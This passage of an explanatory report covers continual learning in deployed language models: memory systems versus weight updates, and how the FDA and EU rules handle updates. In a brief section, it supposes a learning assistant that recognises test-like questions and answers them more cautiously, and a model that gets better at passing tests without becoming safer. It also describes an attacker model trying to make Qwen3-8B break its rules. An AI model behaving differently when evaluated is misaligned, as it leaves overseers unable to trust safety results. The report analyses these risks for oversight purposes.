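To keep that option, a developer can leave the weights fixed and store corrections as text. OpenAI did this for both the sycophantic update and the goblins, using standing instructions as a quick repair. When there are too many corrections to include in every conversation, the developer can store them in a memory, and a search program selects the entries that look relevant.

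### Writing, retrieving, applying and revising

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe a memory called Spark, which their own company makes. Many AI agents can share it. In their experiments, an entry goes through four stages:

1. Writing: after a conversation ends, the model learns how it turned out and writes a rule of the form "WHEN this situation THEN this action". If the rule comes from a correction, a program rejects it when it omits a decisive detail such as an amount. The model can't save anything mid-conversation, which keeps confident mistakes out of the memory.
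2. Retrieving: each rule comes with a question that a later agent might ask. The model has to decide to search, and Spark ranks the results by relevance and by how useful they proved before.
3. Applying: before an important action, the model must reread any verified rule it found, then follow it or explain why it doesn't apply. If a rule conflicts with the company's documents, the documents win.
4. Revising: the model rates the rules it retrieved. If two verified rules cover similar situations but require different actions, it merges them into one rule with two branches. Spark also removes duplicates and outdated entries.

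The airline's entry might be "WHEN a customer asks for a refund on a standard ticket more than 14 days after buying it THEN refuse". This directly covers a request on day 20. The comparison with the rival airline would need its own entry, or the model would have to work it out.

### What frozen models learned from feedback

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, which work like the airline tasks, with a simulated customer and a final check of the database. The model can always search about 700 policy documents. The researchers compared three conditions:

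- With no memory, the model has only the policy documents.
- With verdicts, it also learns after each attempt whether it succeeded. After a failure, it may record only what to avoid.
- With corrections, it also receives the right sequence of actions after a failure.

The model attempted every task four times, finishing one round of all 97 before starting the next. The memory began empty.

| Model | Feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
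|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth. The improvement came after the first round, as we would expect if the memory caused it.

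But models that solved a task once didn't always solve it again, so having a rule in memory evidently doesn't ensure the same behaviour every time. With corrections, Mistral Large repeated a success on the next attempt 65% of the time, hardly more than the 61% it managed with no memory. Claude Sonnet 5 improved more, from 70% with no memory to 83% with corrections.

The lessons also did little for other tasks. By the time the model reached the later tasks, the memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones, but the model's first attempts went about as well as they did without a memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own decisive rule. In the terms used for model edits, the corrections often held, but the experiment shows no sign that they propagated.

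Since each task came up four times, the memory might have stored the answers. The researchers reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time and that the memory never receives the customer's hidden instructions. The model therefore has to recognise the situation before it can use a rule. They acknowledge they didn't test new kinds of task.

Corrections stored as text can also be used by a different model, whereas a LoRA adapter works only with the model it was trained for. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules. An airline that switched to a new model could therefore keep its corrections.

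These results come from a company testing its own product, with one run per condition and feedback that was always accurate. Kongsilp's experiments show that learning can go much worse when the feedback is a customer's polite thanks.

### Two experiments that favour the weights

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, reached the opposite conclusion about text. Their system, whose name stands for "continual learning as a service", collects a deployed model's conversations and trains a LoRA adapter on them while the model keeps working. It can use each conversation for many updates before discarding it.

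Qwen3-8B had a system prompt with several rules. Another model had up to three attempts to write a message that would make Qwen3-8B break one, and learned from each failed attempt. A program checked Qwen3-8B's answers. Qwen3-8B went through 100 of these scenarios in five successive groups of 20.

In the text version, the weights stayed fixed and the feedback on earlier attacks went into the system prompt. Once the prompt reached 20,000 tokens, the oldest feedback dropped out. The table shows how often the model followed its rules. "Forgetting" is the average drop from the best score on an earlier group to the final score on that same group.

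| Method | Groups not yet seen | All groups at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Feedback as text | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| Weights, REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| Weights, SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

SDPO, the self-distillation method that Kleine Buening and colleagues applied to users' replies, did far better than the text version. REINFORCE++, a reinforcement learning method that uses only pass-or-fail scores, caused almost as much forgetting as the text version. It also collapsed when the researchers kept conversations for up to 50 updates. All the scores are for attacks of the same kind, so they can't show whether training damaged unrelated skills.

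Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, combined text with training. Their method repeats two stages:

1. The model reads records of its own attempts at a task and writes down general lessons, adding to those it already has.
2. Self-distillation, much like that of Shenfeld and colleagues, trains the lessons into the weights. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that reads the lessons.

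The improved model then makes new attempts, which produce better lessons. No stage needs a score, because the games output a text description of what each move did.

They tested this on two small grid games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban the player must push a box onto a target. The table gives the share of games won after one round.

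| Game and material | Nothing added | Material in the prompt | Trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, raw records | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| Sokoban, lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

Adding more lessons to the prompt helped at first and then stopped helping. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the prompt filling up.

On Frozen Lake, the small model won 18.0% of games with a larger model's lessons in its prompt, compared with 23.8% with its own. This seems to conflict with Mistral Large's success with Claude's rules. The difference may be that the banking rules recorded the right action, which any model can copy, while a game strategy may be too hard for a smaller model to carry out.

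### Whether the experiments are comparable

The three experiments don't show whether text or training works better. Tablan and colleagues didn't train any weights. Fallah and colleagues put raw feedback in the prompt instead of short rules, and didn't use search to select the relevant parts. The Sokoban results suggest that this weakened their text version, since raw records helped much less than lessons did.

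The tasks also differ. In the banking test, the model lacked knowledge that a rule could supply. In the CLaaS test, the rules were already in the prompt but the model didn't obey them under pressure, so more text is unlikely to help.

Only Dong and colleagues gave the same lessons to a version that stored them as text and a version that trained on them. The trained version scored 3 points higher in one game and 7 in the other, but the comparison isn't quite equal because its training also used at least 1,280 other recorded games. For changed facts, text did better. The best of the eight update methods compared earlier rewrote the model's instructions. The evidence so far favours text for facts and rules, and training for skills and habits the model must show under pressure.

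### How stored text becomes inconsistent

A memory can return an old entry together with its replacement. Suppose the airline's memory contains last spring's rule, "WHEN a standard ticket is 20 days old THEN refund it", and a new entry that gives the refund window as 14 days. A customer asks about a ticket bought 20 days ago. The old rule shares more words with the question, so it may rank higher. It still applies to tickets bought before the change, so deleting it isn't a complete solution.

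Models handle such conflicts poorly. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which newer information makes a memory outdated. It found that a model may recognise that a memory is outdated and still fail to apply the newer information. Questions that assumed the old fact was still true were especially misleading. For example, a customer who asks "How do I claim my 30-day refund?" could mislead the airline's assistant.

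The search can also miss a relevant entry. If the memory contains the answer "Our refund terms are more generous than the rival's", a question about the rival will probably retrieve that answer but not the entry about the new refund window, so the model would have no indication that the answer is out of date.

A model may not follow the right text even when it receives it. On the banking benchmark, the best models complete only about 40% of tasks when the necessary documents are in the prompt, according to figures that Tablan and colleagues cite. In the CLaaS experiment, the untrained model kept to its rules 54.3% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, but only 16.1% when the attacker had five.

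If the search misses the new rule or the model doesn't follow it, the airline's assistant may use the 30-day window it learned in training. Suppose the search finds the rule in 95% of relevant conversations and the model follows it in 95% of those. The assistant then applies the new window in about 90% of relevant conversations, and customers with identical tickets get different answers.

### Truth maintenance

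Computer scientists worked on outdated conclusions long before language models. A truth maintenance system, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, records the reasons for each belief. When a reason fails, the system withdraws every belief that has lost its support, then every belief that depended on those. Suppose the airline withdraws the 30-day window:

| Belief | Recorded reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|
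| This ticket is refundable | 30-day window, bought 20 days ago | Withdrawn |
| Our terms are more generous than the rival's | 30-day window, rival's 21-day window | Withdrawn |
| That ticket is refundable | 30-day window and purchase date, or the airline cancelled the flight | Kept, because the cancellation is enough |

In the AGM theory of belief revision, logic can't determine which beliefs to give up. Here the airline has decided which reason failed, and the records show what depended on it. The system still doesn't supply new conclusions, so a person or the model has to compare 14 days with 21 to find that the rival is now more generous.

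Most memory systems for language models don't record which conclusions depend on which premises. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) notes that four well-known systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Zep, specify no way to work out which earlier conclusions no longer hold once a premise is rejected. Several projects from 2026 add a way to do this.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present Tether, a memory they built for agents that check and publish things like software packages. In one of their simulated histories, an agent checks a software library in session 1 and records that it passed. The library depends on another component, which depends on a signing key. In session 23 the user mentions that the key is no longer valid, without naming the library. When the user asks the agent to publish the library in session 29, an ordinary memory returns only the record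 that it passed.

When Tether stores a result, it also stores the exact versions of everything the result depends on. When the agent later retrieves the result, a program traces those dependencies through the whole memory. If any of them has failed or has a newer version, the result comes back marked as unsettled, and the agent has to check it again.

The researchers compared Tether with other memory systems on 720 requests. The table shows how often the agent published something that was faulty because of a component it depended on, and how many checks the agent made for each item.

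| Memory | Faulty items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti, the engine behind Zep | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with all earlier passes withdrawn after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent didn't rely on them and rechecked most items. Withdrawing every earlier pass was as safe as Tether but meant unnecessarily rechecking items that hadn't changed.

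Tether works only if it records the links. In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the message that asked for the check. When the dependencies came up two sessions after the check, the agent published 22.1% of the faulty items. It published one of 370 faulty items when the links were complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. With a weaker model, which missed more links and more failures, the rate in the main test rose to 30.1%. Wang and colleagues advise checking everything if the links may be incomplete and a single bad release would be unacceptable.

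*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateGraph, which tries to find the links itself. Suppose an assistant has noted that a user is free on Friday afternoon and has planned a meeting for 3 p.m. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. For each pair of notes that might be related, a model judges whether the second would still hold if the first were no longer true and everything else stayed the same. If not, StateGraph records a strict link. If the first note only partly supports the second, the link is weak.

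When a note fails, StateGraph withdraws the notes with a strict link to it, unless they have other support, and marks those with a weak link as uncertain. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, StateGraph scored 6.9 points higher than CUPMem, an earlier system, at finding consequences one step away, and 26 points higher at three or more steps. The test is small, and the researchers call the evidence initial.

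Two related systems deal with problems the airline would have. *PACMI* (2026) keeps replaced entries because they are still the right answers to questions about the past, such as one about last year's tickets. *TRACE* (2026) has a model check whether a newer statement makes an older one unusable. For example, a chat about trains doesn't invalidate an itinerary, but a new destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one. Because models make these judgements, *TRACE* isn't guaranteed to find every dependency.

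None of these systems can withdraw what training has put into the weights, because nobody has a record of the reasons behind that content. A memory with links can withdraw the stored note "Our terms are more generous than the rival's", but the model may still make the same claim because of its training.

### The dispute over fixed weights

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that models will have to store what they learn in their weights. He thinks the most useful information appears only after deployment, when it becomes clear what people use a model for and which mistakes it makes. Laboratories can simulate coding tasks thousands of times, but not an election campaign or a new business. Patel argues that if the weights never change, whatever a model learns from such work is lost.

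He also doubts that a model can keep everything in its input. The stored material would grow with every user. People instead compress what they learn, and he believes this helps them generalise. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse on long inputs if they were trained on short ones.

Patel also describes the argument he opposes, that long enough inputs could make changing the weights unnecessary. On this view, training is a one-time cost spread over billions of conversations, so the important ability is learning within a conversation, and models keep getting better at it.

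The experiments give each side some support. The Frozen Lake and Sokoban results fit Patel's point about compression, since the same lessons worked better in the weights. The Tether experiments also suggest that longer inputs aren't enough by themselves. The model still published 25% of the faulty items when it could see the entire memory of separate facts, both when storing results and when using them. But these results are for particular models, and a later model might reason better over the same text.

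Patel's objection about growth applies mainly to keeping everything in the input. A searchable memory can grow while the model reads only a few entries at a time. But the model then depends on the search, which can miss the relevant entry.

Leaving the weights alone also has practical advantages. Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes changes to memory and instructions as comparatively cheap, easy to inspect and reversible, with a person able to approve each one. Before a company lets a model's weights change routinely, it needs ways to keep out bad data, protect privacy, detect forgetting and undo mistakes. Tablan and colleagues add that each new set of weights needs another safety evaluation.

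However, the model has to process stored text again in every conversation that uses it. A 1,000-word policy used in a million conversations adds a billion words of input. Gradient Flow reports that several start-ups are therefore trying to compress frequently used information into the system. It expects regular weight updates to begin with high-volume work where feedback is clear. Cursor's coding model fits that description.

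A company can train some corrections into the weights and store others as text. A calm tone under pressure is hard to write as a rule and seldom needs reversing, so it suits training. The refund rule is short, exact and likely to change again, so it suits stored text. If the airline trained the 14-day window into the weights and later extended it to 21 days, the new text would have to override both the 14-day answer and the old 30-day one.

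## Rules for medical devices and other systems that change after approval

A safety test result applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. Once the developer changes the weights, the result may be out of date, and only another test can settle whether it is. A company can repeat its own release checks before each update, but a regulator that approves a product once, before it goes on sale, has the harder task of deciding which updates need a new approval. Requiring approval for every update delays corrections, while requiring it for none means the product can drift away from the version that passed.

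The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans to regulate medical software that manufacturers keep retraining. The manufacturer describes the updates it plans to make in the original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The agency proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

### What a change control plan contains

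The current guidance is the August 2025 edition of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends a plan in three parts, which the FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance explains in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it, and how the device should perform afterwards. It also gives the expected frequency of updates and indicates whether software will make them automatically.
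- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use.

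Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make any change the plan describes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If it can't, for instance because the retrained model misses a performance target, it will probably need a new application. Releasing the update without one would generally put the device in breach of US law, and the FDA could seize it. Changing the plan itself usually takes a new application too.

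### A patient monitor

One of the FDA's examples, summarised by the design firm StarFish Medical, is intensive-care software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model on more real-world data to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software catches, stays within a set margin. The first row of the table is the FDA's example, and the other rows apply the general rules to the same device.

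| Update | New application? |
|---|---|
| Retraining cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within the margin | No |
| Retraining cuts false alarms, but sensitivity falls too far | Probably, if the manufacturer still wants to release it |
| Retraining passes, but the manufacturer skipped part of the protocol | Probably |
| The software starts to diagnose the cause of the instability | Almost certainly, because its intended use has changed |
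| A minor fix with no significant effect on safety or effectiveness | No, but the manufacturer must record it |

Suppose the original software catches 95% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The manufacturer has to show, with 95% confidence, that the new version catches at least 93%. If it catches 94.5% of 1,000 emergencies in the test, it passes, because the lower end of the confidence interval is about 93.1%. With only 300 emergencies, the same rate fails because the lower end drops to 91.9%. The protocol therefore has to specify the size of the test as well as the margin.

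Which version the manufacturer uses for comparison also matters. If each version's sensitivity only had to be within two percentage points of the previous one's, ten updates could lower it from 95% to 75%. Cursor's coding model could have declined the same way. A related problem could arise when a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to one already authorised. To guard against this, the law requires the competitor to use the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has since cleared a modified version in a separate application.

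The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. Regulators elsewhere are also adopting the idea. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published guidance meant to harmonise such plans for software.

### The EU's rules on substantial modification

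The EU's AI Act covers many products besides medical devices. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products and AI for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The airline's refund assistant would probably not be high-risk, but a tool that ranked the airline's job applicants would be. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those for accuracy and human oversight.

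These rules don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, explains that this is a change that the initial assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under EU product guidance, the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. To apply this to a neural network, someone must know which behaviours the update left unchanged.

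Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning in use doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and included it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered the change. This resembles the FDA's plan but often involves less outside review, because providers assess most systems for listed uses themselves.

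Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next, and to put safeguards in place. The Act sets no numerical limit. Suppose a hiring tool gives low scores to applicants who have taken a career break, and later retrains on records of successful employees. Few of these applicants were hired, so the records contain few examples of their success, and the retrained tool may score people with career breaks even lower.

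Many ordinary updates are hard to classify. CERRE describes a company that periodically retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. Retraining might slightly change how well the tool works for different groups. In another example, the tool's vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. Whether either update is substantial depends largely on how broadly the provider wrote the original assessment. The European Commission is preparing guidelines.

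An update can also comply with the rules and still cause problems in another system that nobody updated. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its alarms afterwards, with more sensitive alarms for high-risk patients. The maker of the first system then retrains it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients.

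If an update lowers a patient's estimated risk from 12% to 8%, an alarm system that treats anything above 10% as high will give that patient a less sensitive alarm. The new estimate is better, but the alarm system may now miss patients who are getting worse, because its maker tested it with the old estimates. Each system could pass its own assessment while the combination became less safe.

### Evaluations that expire

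The FDA and EU rules still treat an update as an event that someone can plan and test. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers models whose weights change during use. Today a government institute can test a model with frozen weights, and its report remains valid until the next release, but if the model keeps learning, the report no longer describes the model in use.

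The article imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. It identifies three ways the results could become outdated:

- The assistant learns about security flaws from legitimate researchers, so it becomes more capable than the tests showed.
- Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have good reasons, so the assistant learns to give in more easily to everyone.
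- The assistant learns to recognise questions that resemble a test and answers them more cautiously than other questions.

The article says an evaluation would then have a "half-life". For example, if each update has a 0.1% chance of breaking a particular safeguard, the chance that the safeguard still works falls to half after about 693 updates, or nearly five months at one update every five hours. This assumes that the risk is the same each time and that nobody repairs the safeguard. Constant testing could help, but the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

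The article proposes several remedies but develops none of them fully. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, require a log of what it learned, or monitor it continuously instead of approving it once. Developers could keep safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't learn.

Setting a limit on drift requires a good measure of it. Paula and colleagues found that divergence from the original model was only a rough guide to lost accuracy. According to the article, methods that look inside a model are more promising. For example, if researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those features after every update. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature offers some support for this approach because it gave early warning of a known kind of misbehaviour.

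The article's argument depends on developers adopting this kind of learning, which it says hadn't happened at scale for leading models by January 2026. Cursor's model is an intermediate case because its weights can change every few hours, but each checkpoint is fixed. An outside evaluator could in principle test every checkpoint, but only with tests that take less than five hours.

Continual learning also causes problems for alignment training. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, first given in 2025, AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues that many existing methods assume a single, static base model. Her example is reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. If the base model keeps changing, a reward model trained on its earlier answers has to score kinds of answers that were not in its training data. A penalty for moving away from the original model would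 also penalize changes that the model had properly learned since.

Chan connects the problem to catastrophic forgetting and to the philosopher W. V. Quine's view that beliefs form a web, which experience tests as a whole rather than one belief at a time. A safety rule that developers trained into the model is part of such a web, so learning about something else could weaken it.

### Alignment as feedback control

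Some people think alignment can survive continual change if developers keep measuring and correcting the model. *Maintaining Alignment during RSI as a Feedback Control Problem*, an online essay, argues this for AI systems that improve themselves, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). It compares alignment to a flight to Mars. Spacecraft measure how far they are off course and fire their thrusters to correct it, because even after a perfectly aimed launch, small disturbances would grow into errors of millions of kilometres. Similarly, a model's first alignment training might only have to be roughly right.

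Control of this kind requires a target, sensors that measure how far the system is from it, actuators that move the system back, and a short enough delay between measurement and correction. For a language model, the sensors would include safety tests and checks of its internal features, and fine-tuning could be an actuator.

A simple equation shows what this can achieve. Let e be the size of a fault, such as sycophancy, measured in points. Each update adds d points, and the developer then removes a fraction g of the measured fault. If the test is wrong by b points, the fault after the next update is

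e + d − g(e + b)

Suppose each update adds 1 point to a fault. Without correction, the fault reaches 100 points after 100 updates. If the developer removes half of the measured fault each time and the test is accurate, the fault settles at 2 points. If the test reads 10 points too low, the fault settles at 12. Removing all of the measured fault each time (g = 1) only lowers this to 11, because the correction doesn't remove the test's own error.

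Correcting a model from delayed measurements can make a fault worse. Suppose a fault of 10 points appears once, and the developer corrects by the full measured amount at every update, using measurements that are two updates old. The fault then goes 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30, and the swings keep growing. An airline assistant corrected this way would alternate between granting too many refunds and refusing too many. If the developer corrected by half the measured amount instead, the swings would die away. The essay suggests pausing the model after each round until the measurements are ready. That works for tests that take a day, but some faults, such as code that loses data a month later, take too long to appear.

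In a reply to the essay, a reader objects that nobody can define the target clearly or reliably measure a model's distance from it. The reader says that developers with a reliable measure could train directly towards the target without control theory, while training on an unreliable measure would exploit its errors. Another reply points out that engineers know the physics of a rocket's flight, but nobody knows the equivalent for a self-improving model.

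The evidence on actuators is fairly encouraging. A little retraining realigned the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code, though the researchers already knew about the fault. OpenAI was also able to reverse its sycophantic ChatGPT update, but its release checks hadn't measured sycophancy. The feedback-control view is convincing for faults that developers can measure, but feedback control provides no protection against other faults.

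### Whether a plan can cover a general model

The patient monitor can make two main kinds of mistake, missed emergencies and false alarms, so the rates of these two errors cover most of what an update could damage. The airline could try to write a similar plan for retraining its assistant. The description of modifications would be easy to write, since it might allow the refund window to change to any number of days the airline publishes. The protocol could test requests on both sides of the new limit, as well as last year's tickets, the exchange window and the comparison with the rival.

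The impact assessment would be much harder, because it has to cover everything else the update might change. OpenAI probably didn't list goblins among the risks of a playful personality, and few developers would expect poisonous fish recipes to affect the answers to someone bored on a fishing trip.

Testers can find some faults without listing them in advance by reading a random sample of conversations. If they find no faults in 3,000 conversations, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.1%. In a product with a million conversations a day, that allows up to about 1,000 faulty ones. Testers can also miss faults in the conversations they read, because a flattering answer can look like a good one.

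The FDA considers similar difficulties in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that is not yet guidance. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks testing every conceivable input is impractical. It is exploring an approach closer to how doctors qualify, with a broad test of competence followed by evidence from realistic or actual clinical use.

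An exam works for doctors partly because someone who answers its questions well usually knows the rest of the subject too. This may be less true of language models. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests were almost unrelated. Those tests didn't measure medical knowledge, so the FDA's approach might do better, but that would need checking. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the more basic objection that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should decide what counts as passing when a device gives varied answers and may change continuously.

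A plan is more realistic if it covers a narrow product built on a general model and limits how the product can change. The airline's plan could let staff edit the stored refund policy after a short set of tests, but require a much broader evaluation whenever the weights change. Policy edits can have side effects too, but staff can undo them in a minute.

But the company that sells a product often doesn't control the model's weights. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device may change because another company has updated the underlying model. The options the FDA is considering range from a note in the manufacturer's records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Under any of these options, the manufacturer can test the new model before patients depend on it only if the model's developer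 keeps the old version available during testing.
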